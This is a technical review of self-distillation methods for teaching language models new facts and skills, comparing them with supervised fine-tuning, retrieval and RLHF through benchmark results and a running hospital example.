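It is also unclear whether students learn facts best from their own attempts. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy training was consistently worse than off-policy training on two sets of questions about documents. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite, but for tool use rather than new facts.

A likely reason for the difference is that a student cannot produce an arbitrary fact by chance. Suppose a document gives a door code as 7304 and the student writes 2851. The teacher can correct the first digit, but it must then continue from the student's wrong digits, so it has little chance to teach the other three. If the teacher writes the text, the student sees all four digits in order. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* proposes choosing between the two kinds of training for each token, based on how much the teacher and student disagree.

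### Who should write the questions?

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for every step of its method, prompt distillation. The model writes questions and answers about a passage, then acts as the teacher by scoring those answers with the passage in its prompt. The student is the same model with a LoRA module switched on, so memory doesn't have to hold a second model.

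They tested this on four collections of about 200 passages each, from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. The table shows averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.6 |
| Training on the raw text | 46.5 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 80.7 |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4 |
| Untrained model with a document search | 89.2 |
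| Prompt distillation with a document search | 90.0 |

The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, or about 150 per passage, so many test questions probably had a close match in the training data. This does not invalidate the result, since the aim is to cover each passage thoroughly, but it shows that the method needs a lot of generated text.

The average slipped to 87.7 per cent when a stronger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, wrote the answers. Only the smallest student that Kujanpää and colleagues tried, with 3 billion parameters, did better with a larger model's answers, by about two points. They think a student taught by a different model spends some of its training imitating that model's style.

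Other experiments mostly agree. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 per cent after training on text from a model of its own size and 62.3 per cent after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter one. Zweiger and colleagues had mixed results. When their model learned one passage at a time, it scored 46.3 per cent with notes by GPT-4.1 and 39.7 per cent with its own. With 200 passages at once, its own notes were slightly better, at 41.0 per cent against 39.4. A hospital that has to keep its documents on its own server may therefore find a fairly small model good enough to write the training text, since writing about a passage it can see is much easier for a model than answering from memory.

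### Why variety matters

An earlier method, EntiGraph, used a stronger model to write the training text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), GPT-4 expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, and Llama 3 8B then trained on them. This is ordinary distillation, but the way GPT-4 wrote the text influenced later work. It listed the people, places and things in each document, then described how they were related. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the method, the training gave 80 per cent of the improvement that came from having the documents available. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents soon stopped helping.

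In Active Reading, developed by Lin and colleagues, the model generates study strategies suited to a document, such as making a timeline for a historical period, then applies each one separately to produce training text. One version of the prompt mentions the kind of test the model will be given, such as a trivia competition. Each text-generation method in the table produced roughly 4 billion words.

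| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia facts (%) | Questions on company filings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told about the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |

Lin and colleagues suspect that the student learned more from Active Reading's text than from the question-answer pairs because the text varied more in wording. Greater coverage of the answers does not explain the difference, since the question-answer pairs covered slightly more of them in a sample the researchers checked.

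Zweiger and colleagues instead trained the model to write more useful notes, using a system called SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models). For each passage, the model writes five sets of notes, each a list of the passage's implications. A temporary copy of the model trains on each list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model then trains on the highest-scoring list for each passage, using 50 such lists per round. After two rounds, its notes raised accuracy to 47.0 per cent for single passages and 43.8 per cent for 200 passages, ahead of GPT-4.1's notes in both cases.

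The model writes all the notes itself, but SEAL needs reference questions and answers for every passage used in this training, and most hospital documents have none. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) adds that people designed the template for the notes. Each round of training took about six hours on two high-end processors because it involved 750 trial updates.

### Learning without generated text

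*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts), a method that doesn't require a model to generate training text. DiSC takes a sentence from a document and shows the teacher everything before it. The student sees only the sentence and learns to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. Both start as the same model, so this is self-distillation even though the text comes from the document.

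Suppose a notice reads "The stroke unit moved to Building C in May. Ambulances now take stroke patients to Building C." At the end of the second sentence, the teacher gives "C" a high probability because its context includes the first sentence. The student's context doesn't, so it gives "C" a lower probability, and training reduces the difference. The student learns nothing from the first "C", because the teacher has no earlier text to predict it from either. DiSC should therefore miss any fact that a document gives once and never refers to again, such as a dose in the last line.

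Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what the models know, then tested them with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include outdated facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.5 per cent before training, 40.9 after next-word training on the stories, 42.9 when it also trained on its own paraphrases, and 44.2 with DiSC. On biomedical documents, the score rose from 70.2 per cent to 77.4 with next-word training and to 81.7 with DiSC. Across four models and both sets of documents, DiSC beat next-word training in six of eight comparisons and did less damage to other abilities.

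These gains are modest, but DiSC takes little compute and cannot add false statements to the training text. It could suit a hospital with far more documents than its staff have time to turn into questions.

### Adding more documents

A model that has learned 200 passages well may not learn 20,000 as well. Lin and colleagues achieved 66.3 per cent using articles that made up about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered the loss by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They then trained the model on a trillion tokens of generated text about all of Wikipedia, which raised its score on a broader set of obscure questions from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent.

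The errors made during training were plausible. When asked who received a certain award in 2010, one partly trained model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. A comparable error in a hospital would be to state a dose that belongs to a different drug.

A model updated on one document after another can also forget the earlier ones. Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on a series of eight passages and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to SEAL accepting updates without checking them, and adds a check that rejects or scales down harmful ones. A hospital could avoid stacking updates by retraining the original model on the full current set of documents each time, but this would take more compute.

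### How an invented detail becomes a fact

Suppose a guideline reads "Reduce the dose in patients with kidney disease", and the model's note reads "Halve the dose in patients with kidney disease". The guideline never gave an amount, but SFT still trains the student to write "Halve". The same model will probably add the same amount when it writes a paraphrase, a summary and a question. The student then sees the invented amount many times in varied wording, which is how these methods teach true facts.

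Matching a teacher's probabilities gives some protection against errors in the generated text. The teacher has the guideline in its prompt, so it may give "Reduce" a higher probability even while it scores a note that says "Halve". Kujanpää and colleagues found evidence of this when they made the model's word choices more random, which produced more flawed answers. SFT's score fell by 2.4 points on average, while prompt distillation's rose by 1.1, apparently because it benefited from the variety without having to copy the flaws.

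Those flaws were random slips, however. As with filtering, the protection is weaker against a mistake that the model makes consistently.

The wording of the prompt affects the risk. Lin and colleagues tell the model to paraphrase without adding material, while SEAL uses a prompt for implications that follow "directly or indirectly" from the passage, which encourages the model to go beyond it. The usual tests take their questions from the documents, so they measure how many true facts the student learned but not how many false ones. A hospital should have a clinician compare a sample of the notes with their source passages, and should ask the trained model some questions the documents don't answer.

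### Leaving the documents outside the model

The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model unchanged. For each question, software searches the documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. The table compares the two approaches.

| Test | Trained model without documents (%) | Untrained model with documents (%) | Trained model with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
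| 2025 disasters, all details correct (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 89 | 91 | |
| Four collections of passages (Kujanpää and colleagues) | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Questions that combine two passages (Kujanpää and colleagues) | 73.7 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Obscure Wikipedia facts (Lin and colleagues) | 66.3 | 65.9 | |
| Company filings (Lin and colleagues) | 26.8 | 44.4 | |

Training comes close to retrieval on simple factual questions but falls behind when the model has to combine facts or reason about them. The one result in favour of training is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model in that comparison probably made poor use of the documents. It had no chat training, and a larger chat model given the same documents scored 90.6 per cent.

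However, Shenfeld et al. and Lin et al. gave the untrained model the right document every time. A real search sometimes fails, especially when documents look alike, as discharge letters do. When Kujanpää et al. used a real search, prompt distillation scored slightly higher than retrieval (79.5 per cent against 78.6) on Reddit posts, many of which follow the same pattern.

Retrieval adds a little computation to every question, because the software has to search and the model has to read a longer prompt. Training needs more computation at the start. Prompt distillation took 24 hours on one processor for each collection of about 200 passages, so it is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about documents that rarely change.

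Retrieval has its clearest advantage in correcting facts. When a hospital replaces a file, the next answer can use the new version and cite it for the doctor. Correcting a trained model requires new notes and more training, and the model may still retain the old fact. Even with DiSC, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the wrong option for more than half of the changed facts.

Eyuboglu and colleagues store what a model learns from a set of documents in a separate file of key and value vectors, called a cartridge. The model generates questions about the documents and answers them, and training on this material updates the cartridge while the model's own weights stay frozen. Answers were as good as with the full documents in the prompt, and the cartridges took up 38.6 times less memory. Training one took about half an hour on eight high-end processors. When a guideline changes, a hospital can delete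 the old cartridge and train another without affecting the model's other knowledge.

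## Comparison with fine-tuning on curated data

Suppose the hospital can pay specialists to answer 2,000 of its questions, which would take about 330 hours at ten minutes per answer. The hospital could then train its model to copy the answers or give them to a teacher model as hints. It could also save the money and let the model write its own answers. The choice affects how well the model learns the field, how much it forgets about everything else, and how much the training costs.

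### Methods that still need curated answers

Much of the evidence for self-distillation comes from methods that use the same curated answers as SFT. In SDFT, the teacher receives an expert's answer before it scores the student's attempt. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang et al., 2024) describes an older method, also called SDFT, in which the model rewrites the curated answers in its own words and then trains on the new versions. For example, it might rewrite a specialist's "Withhold ACEi, recheck K+ 48h" as "Stop the ACE inhibitor and measure the potassium again after 48 hours."

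Yang, Pang and colleagues argue that models forget mainly because task data differ from what the models would write themselves. In their experiments with Llama-2-chat, having the model rewrite the answers reduced forgetting, and accuracy on the new tasks was as good as or better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither method saves the specialists any work, because both need curated answers. Only a pipeline in which the model writes both the questions and the answers, such as On-Policy Self-Training, removes that need.

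### SDFT in chemistry, tool use and medicine

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three kinds of task, using the same demonstrations for SFT and SDFT. They also measured general ability with six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, programming and instruction following, on which the model averaged 65.5 per cent before training.

| Field | New task, untrained (%) | New task, SFT (%) | New task, SDFT (%) | General ability after SFT (%) | General ability after SDFT (%) |
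|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did better than SFT on every new task and lost at most one point of general ability, while SFT lost between 5 and 12 points. More than half of the largest loss came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. After SFT on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 per cent, while the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell only from 71.7 to 64.6. This loss of instruction-following would matter to a hospital that wants summaries in a fixed format.

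The experiment may overstate how much general ability SFT must lose, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the new task. A more cautiously trained version might have kept more. To restore general ability, they also trained the SFT model further on general prompts, using the original model as the teacher. For the model fine-tuned on chemistry, this raised general ability from 53.4 to 60.2 per cent and hardly changed the chemistry score.

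A single model trained on the three skills in turn retained the earlier skills with SDFT. With SFT, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved on to the next.

SDFT's advantage on the new tasks remained when each model had up to 128 attempts per question. SDFT therefore seems to have done more than make the model give its best existing answers more often. But the medical result is modest in absolute terms, since the trained model got about 60 per cent of the questions wrong.

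"Expert demonstration" is also a generous term for the chemistry data. GPT-4o wrote up to eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept one that picked the correct option. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a stronger model's filtered output, and doesn't show how either method would work with answers written by chemists.

#### Model size and reasoning

Larger models make better use of demonstrations, so they gain more from SDFT. In chemistry, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but about 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion.

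SDFT and SFT differed most on a model that already reasoned at length. SDFT raised the medical accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent, while SFT on the same brief answers lowered it to 23.5 per cent. SFT also shortened the model's responses by 29 per cent, apparently because the model learned to copy the style of the data. This result is especially relevant to hospitals, where clinicians usually record their decisions but not every step that led to them.

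### Why copying outside text changes a model more

When SFT trains a model on a curated answer, a word the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The largest adjustments therefore come from words the model was unlikely to choose. Some of these carry medical content, but others are the writer's abbreviations and phrasing.

A student model trained on its own output already assigns high probability to most of the words in it. A teacher model that is given a hint mainly changes the predictions that the hint affects.

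Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using answers to tool-use tasks. They looked at points where the next word was uncertain even for a teacher model with the answer in its prompt, for example where it could be "weight" or "mass".

| | Probability of the word in the curated answer | Combined probability of the untrained model's five favourite words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.10 | 0.88 |
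| Teacher with the answer in its prompt | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Model after SFT | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The two columns can overlap because the word in the curated answer is sometimes one of the five most likely words. SFT almost eliminated the model's usual alternatives, even where they were good. Matching the teacher's predictions would have required a much smaller change.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *OPDArena*, training five Qwen models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured how much each method changed the models' next-word predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For the three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SFT changed predictions on mathematics two to three times as much as self-distillation with the solutions as hints did, and predictions on unrelated tests 11 to 14 times as much. Models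 whose predictions changed more on the unrelated tests also tended to forget more.

SFT used a learning rate ten times higher in this experiment, which probably accounts for some of the difference. However, Xu, Ye and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the models at the lower rate, using the SFT models as teachers. The copies trained on their own attempts, not on the outside solutions, but still lost between 2.2 and 4.1 points on the unrelated tests. Training a model on its own text is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the teacher has already learned habits from outside text.

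The SFT teachers had a habit of starting answers with "Okay" or "Alright", as the worked solutions did. These openings were not among the untrained models' 16 most likely first words. Removing the teacher's feedback on only the first word raised the students' mathematics scores by an average of 3.4 points. Teaching the openings had apparently interfered with learning the mathematics.

### Less forgetting or less learning?

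Forgetting has to be compared between models that have learned similar amounts, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning very little. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about recent news, SDFT preserved its general ability much better than SFT did, but taught it almost none of the news. The model answered 0.3 per cent of the questions correctly before training, 48.3 per cent after SFT and 5.8 per cent after SDFT.

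The mathematics results from Xu, Ye and colleagues show a similar pattern. In the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SFT raised mathematics scores by 9.8 to 16.0 points and lowered scores on unrelated tests by 2.8 to 4.5 points. Self-distillation with solutions as hints changed scores on the unrelated tests by less than half a point, but its effect on mathematics ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0. These models had no chat training, which may have made it harder for the teacher to use a hint.

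SDFT also did poorly in a direct comparison on tool use and three scientific subjects. The table shows average scores from Zhu and colleagues. Their own method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, trains the student to match an informed teacher's probabilities along the curated answer, so neither model has to generate text.

| Model | Untrained (%) | SFT (%) | SDFT (%) | Gold-Conditioned Distillation (%) |
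|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

SDFT beat SFT in only two of the 16 combinations of model and task. When the models were trained on tool use, SDFT caused less forgetting than SFT in three of the four. It caused more in the fourth, Qwen3-8B-Base, mostly because the IFEval score fell from 40.8 to 17.1 per cent.

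The apparent contradiction with Shenfeld and colleagues may come from differences in how the two teams set up their comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that SDFT usually benefited from a second pass through the data, while SFT usually did not. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for every method, which may be unfair if the methods need different ones. For the two models in which they trained all the weights, they used a learning rate at the top of the range Shenfeld and colleagues tried. The Llama model ended below its starting score, so its training may have become unstable.

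#### A larger comparison

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the best evidence on how these results fit together. Zuin, Huet and colleagues ran 1,200 self-distillation experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-3B, varying the source of the training text, the teacher's update rate and the form of KL divergence. They compared the results with SFT at seven learning rates.

Models learned the most from SFT in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, but they also lost 3 to 21 points of general ability. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B on tool use and on chemistry, both of which Shenfeld and colleagues had also tested. Their finding that models learn more from SDFT than from SFT is therefore probably correct for those tasks, but it does not hold generally.

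Self-distillation usually had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Zuin and colleagues grouped their runs by task, source of training text and form of KL divergence, which gave 20 groups per model. Self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT at the same level of learning in 17 groups for Qwen and 14 for Ministral. This trade-off matters to a hospital that wants one model for many jobs. If the hospital needs a model only to extract side effects from letters, it might reasonably accept more forgetting in return for higher accuracy.

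The experiments also help explain why researchers disagree about moving-average teachers. For Qwen on tool use and chemistry, a frozen teacher was nearly the best choice, while on other tasks, most of the improvement came from a moving one. On every task, performance fell when the teacher moved too fast. At the fastest rate, where the teacher took a quarter of its weights from the student at each step, the trained Qwen model did no better than the untrained one. The hospital would have to find a suitable rate for its own task.

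#### Tasks that contradict the model's habits

Zuin and colleagues included two tasks with rules that conflict with what a model has already learned. One was arithmetic in base nine, and the other used a rotated compass, so that moving one cell "down" from (−2, 3) led to (−3, 3) instead of (−2, 2). On these tasks, training on text written by the informed teacher added a median of 8 points over training on the student's own attempts, and hardly affected forgetting. On ordinary tasks, the source of the text made little difference.

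This is plausible because a student that always calculates in base ten rarely writes anything that a teacher could develop into a base-nine solution. A hospital whose triage scale runs in the opposite direction from the usual one could face a similar problem, in which case it should train the student on text from the teacher.

### Training without curated answers

*On-Policy Self-Training* gives the most direct comparison between curated data and data the model writes itself. The table shows the two Gemma 4 models' average scores on three tests when they answered immediately, and on four tests when they reasoned first.

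| Training | E2B, answering immediately (%) | E2B, reasoning first (%) | E4B, answering immediately (%) | E4B, reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 71.3 |
| SFT on curated answers | 43.8 | 62.2 | 52.3 | 74.2 |
| Self-distillation with self-generated data | 45.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| Self-distillation with curated data | 46.6 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 75.3 |

When the smaller model answered immediately, replacing curated data with self-generated data lowered the self-distillation score by 1.0 point. Copying the curated answers instead of using them as hints lowered it by 2.8 points, so how the model used the answers mattered more than their source. For the larger model, the two differences were about equal. When the models reasoned first, self-generated data did at least as well as curated data, though its 0.2-point advantage for the smaller model is well within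 the variation between training runs.

The scores for self-generated data again come from the averaged teacher. On MMLU, the smaller model's student scored below the 47.3 per cent achieved with SFT on curated answers, so some of the apparent advantage of self-generated data may come from averaging the weights.

Curated data was better in mathematics for the smaller model. On GSM8K with reasoning, SFT on curated solutions reached 83.6 per cent, compared with 80.9 for self-generated data. Using the curated solutions as hints gave 85.3. The larger model had almost no gap, with 93.2 per cent for curated SFT and 93.0 for self-generated data, perhaps because it made fewer mistakes in its own solutions.

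These tests cover school mathematics, common sense and general academic knowledge, which the models had already largely learned. The result may not carry over to a narrow specialty. In biomedicine, for example, the self-trained model of Kang and colleagues performed much worse than one trained on human-labelled data.

#### What the model forgot

Sick and colleagues measured forgetting only after training on self-generated data, so their experiments cannot show whether SFT on curated data would have caused more forgetting. They trained the smaller model on topics from MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and GSM8K, then evaluated it on four other tests. Three scores rose, but the score on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 56.5 to 51.6 per cent.

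The choice of topics had a large effect on the MATH-500 score, which fell to 48.0 per cent when the topics came only from MMLU and HellaSwag but rose to 64.1 per cent when they came from MMLU and GSM8K. Adding a few topics from an area the hospital wants to protect, such as dose calculations, might therefore reduce forgetting there. This is worth testing, because adding HellaSwag topics to the MMLU and GSM8K mixture turned the gain into a loss.

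### Adapting a model with a few hundred documents

Some organisations have only a small collection of specialist text, with no questions or answers. *Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of self-distillation for collections of 500 to 4,000 documents. A frozen copy of the original model predicts each next word of the text. The method adjusts these predictions just enough to favour the word that actually comes next, and the student model trains to match the adjusted predictions.

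Suppose a document says "heparin" where the original model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.6, "heparin" 0.2 and other words 0.2. The method multiplies all of these by 1 − α and adds α to "heparin", where

α = (m − p + τ) / (1 + m − p).

Here m is the probability of the model's most probable word, p is the probability of the correct word, and τ is the lead the correct word should have. With τ set to 0.25, as in most experiments, α is 0.46, and the student's target becomes 0.57 for "heparin", 0.32 for "aspirin" and 0.11 for other words. Ordinary fine-tuning would set "heparin" to 1 and everything else to 0. If the model's most probable word is already correct, the method raises its probability by 0.25, up to 1.

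The table shows results for a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on legal text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Fall in perplexity on legal text (%) | Rise in perplexity on general text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.9 | 0.9 |
| LoRA | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Minifinetuning | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning on half legal and half general text | 14.5 | 0.1 |

Models learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning, as they did from SFT in most of the experiments by Zuin and colleagues. With LoRA, which is popular partly because it changes fewer weights, they learned less and forgot more. Mixing in general text beat Minifinetuning on both measures, so Minifinetuning is most useful when suitable general text is unavailable. Belcak and colleagues warn that ordinary web text may be a poor choice for a chat model, because it can disturb what the model learned in later stages of training.

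When trained on only about 500 medical documents, a very small model overfitted within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning and finished worse at predicting new medical text than before training. With minifinetuning, it kept some of its improvement. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning earlier would have avoided much of the damage, but the hospital would need to set aside some of its documents to know when to stop.

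These results measure only how well the models predict text. Belcak and colleagues did not test whether the models answered medical or legal questions better, so a hospital should not assume that they would.

### The cost of labels and computation

Curated data can take a lot of work to produce. Sick and colleagues cite a mathematics collection that needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and an open instruction dataset that involved more than 13,000 volunteers. Few hospitals would attempt anything on this scale, but even a small collection requires expensive clinician time.

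| Method | Curated material | Extra computation compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Questions and answers | None |
| Gold-Conditioned Distillation | Questions and answers | The teacher also reads every answer |
| SDFT | Questions and answers | About 2.5 times the computation and 4 times the training time |
| Minifinetuning | Documents from the field | The original model also reads every document |
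| On-Policy Self-Training | A list of topics | Writing and checking questions, and generating attempts during training |

SDFT's extra time is less of a drawback if SFT would need a further stage to restore lost abilities, since Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the two stages together can take longer than SDFT. They ran each experiment on a single high-end processor, so if a hospital can get access to one, the extra computation would probably cost much less than 330 hours of specialists' time.

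Even if the hospital trains the model without curated answers, it still needs specialists to mark a set of test answers. Otherwise, it will not know whether the model has improved.

### When curated data is the better choice

SFT on curated answers is usually safer for a model that uses hints poorly. Shenfeld et al. and Zhu et al. both found that SDFT did worse than SFT in chemistry with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Size isn't the only factor, because the smaller Gemma 4 model learned well from its own questions. Before training, the hospital can test its model on 100 questions, each with a specialist's answer in the prompt, and check whether the model's reasoning improves. If the model only repeats the answers or ignores them, it will be a poor teacher.

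Curated data also works better when the model lacks the knowledge. The news experiment shows that a student's own attempts are of little use for training when it knows nothing about the subject. SDFT did teach new facts about the disasters of 2025, but there the teacher had the source article as well as the answer. If the hospital has only the answers, Gold-Conditioned Distillation is a reasonable alternative to SFT. On the news questions, it scored slightly higher than SFT with two models and slightly lower with a third. But it caused nearly as much forgetting as SFT, so it lost most of self-distillation's benefit for general ability.

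Copying also suits a wholly new style of answer, because an SDFT teacher shares the student's habits, while SFT trains the model to write in the new style from the first word. This may be why SFT on the worked solutions used by Xu, Ye and colleagues improved their larger models so much. The same training lowered the mathematics score of their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 2.4 points, so some models are too weak to benefit from long solutions even when they copy them.

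If the hospital does choose SFT, it may be able to undo some of the forgetting without further training. Xu, Ye and colleagues mixed the weights of each trained model with those of the original, using the formula

mixed weights = original weights + λ × (trained weights − original weights).

A λ of 0 gives the original model and a λ of 1 gives the trained one. For models trained by SFT, some values in between gave better scores than the fully trained model on both mathematics and the unrelated tests. The hospital could try several values on its marked test answers and keep the one that works best.

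## Comparison with RLHF and other reward-based training

RLHF requires less work from specialists than writing answers does, because they only have to choose which of two answers they prefer. Doctors with no time to write 2,000 answers might still be able to compare 2,000 pairs. A pipeline without RLHF doesn't need these comparisons, but the model also misses whatever it could have learned from them.

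### Filtering as an extreme case of RLHF

RLHF trains a model to maximise

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ original model),

where the reward model supplies the reward, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

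Suppose the model can give only three answers about a patient on ramipril whose potassium is 6.1. A filter rejects the first answer and accepts the other two, which amounts to giving the first a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the ramipril | 0 | 50% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Stop the ramipril | 1 | 30% | 44% | 59% | 60% |
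| Stop the ramipril and repeat the test today | 1 | 20% | 29% | 39% | 40% |

A model trained with SFT on only the accepted answers would also learn the probabilities in the last column. The rejected answer disappears, and the other two keep their original ratio of three to two. Filtering followed by SFT therefore reweights answers in the same way as RLHF with a yes-or-no reward and almost no penalty for changing the model.

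Human preferences can also rank the accepted answers, whereas a model trained on a filter that accepts two answers cannot learn from it that one is better. If doctors like the third answer best and the reward model scores it 2, its probability at β = 1 rises to 53 per cent, while the second answer's falls to 29 per cent.

### The reward hidden in SDFT

The solution also works backwards. Given an answer's probability before and after ideal training, one can calculate the reward that would explain the change:

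reward = β × [ln(new probability) − ln(original probability)] + a constant.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF described in *I-SDPO* (2026), uses this relation to train on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. SDFT has no rankings. Shenfeld and colleagues instead assume that the ideal new model would behave like the current model with an expert demonstration in its prompt. With β set to 1 and the constant dropped, this gives

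reward = ln p(answer | question, demonstration) − ln p(answer | question).

Suppose a demonstration changes the probabilities of the three answers to 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Their rewards are then −1.61, 0 and 1.10. "Stop the ramipril" is acceptable but gets a reward of 0 because the demonstration left its probability unchanged. The reward measures how the demonstration affects the model, not whether an answer is right. If a wrong demonstration makes wrong answers more probable, those answers get a positive reward.

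The assumption is that the teacher's answers are nearly as good as possible and that the teacher stays about as close to the current model as the ideal solution would. The tool-use test by Shenfeld and colleagues supports both parts for tool use, but they might not hold for clinical questions. The mathematical link to reinforcement learning also depends on reverse KL. Forward KL worked better in practice, so the implicit reward is only an approximation for the method as they ran it.

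*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) treats the lack of a reward as a weakness. Most self-distillation moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the teacher predicts. The paper instead uses the RLHF objective to derive a target that reweights the teacher's predictions using an explicit reward.

### Whose judgement the model learns

The equations look alike, but the rewards come from very different places.

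| Method | Source of the judgement | When it changes | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People comparing answers | When people make new comparisons | Anything the raters notice, including tone and caution |
| AI feedback | A language model, often with written principles | When someone changes the judge or the principles | Whatever the judge can recognise |
| GRPO with checkable rewards | A test or known answer | When someone changes the test | Only what the test measures |
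| Self-distillation with a hint | The model's own response to a document, demonstration or error message | After every step with a moving teacher, never with a frozen one | What the model and the hint contain |

Oncologists might want treatment dates at the top of a summary, or prefer a model that admits uncertainty to one that guesses. RLHF can teach a model such preferences through comparisons between answers, even if nobody has written them down. Self-distillation can teach them only if the model already has them or if a prompt or document states them.

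Fresh judgements can help because a model's answers change as it trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports three rounds of DPO on newly generated answers. One score rose from 39.8 after the first round to 43.2 after the second and 45.4 after the third. A moving-average teacher changes much more often, but it adds no new judgement from outside the model.

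#### Inherited preferences

Earlier preference training influences how a model judges its own answers. Some self-distillation experiments have started from Olmo models that had just undergone DPO. When such a model rates its own clinical answers, the ratings partly reflect the preferences of earlier raters, who may have had no medical training.

Further training can also weaken these preferences. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and then tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of realistic requests for which a language model judges the answers. Depending on the training method, its score for creative writing fell from 13.7 to between 8.9 and 11.1, and its score for difficult requests from 14.0 to between 11.2 and 12.3. An AI judge only roughly approximates human taste, but a model can become more accurate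 and less pleasant to use at the same time, so the hospital should have doctors compare answers from before and after training.

### AI feedback

A language model can replace the human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revised its own answers according to written principles, and AI comparisons replaced human ones in judging harmlessness. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Google researchers reported in 2023 that it worked about as well as RLHF for summaries and dialogue. Self-rewarding models, introduced in 2024, scored their own answers and were trained with DPO to prefer the best to the worst, so they also learned from answers that a filter would have discarded.

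A hospital can add some of its preferences without collecting comparisons by writing them as principles, such as "If the patient's kidney function is unknown, say so before suggesting a dose." Doctors still have to think of each principle, and the model has to interpret it correctly.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies on-policy self-distillation to feedback from ordinary conversations, such as a doctor's reply of "Shorter, and put the dose first." Human judgement enters during the adaptation, as it does in RLHF, but nobody has to rank answers. The method would miss errors that doctors overlook and complaints they don't bother to type.

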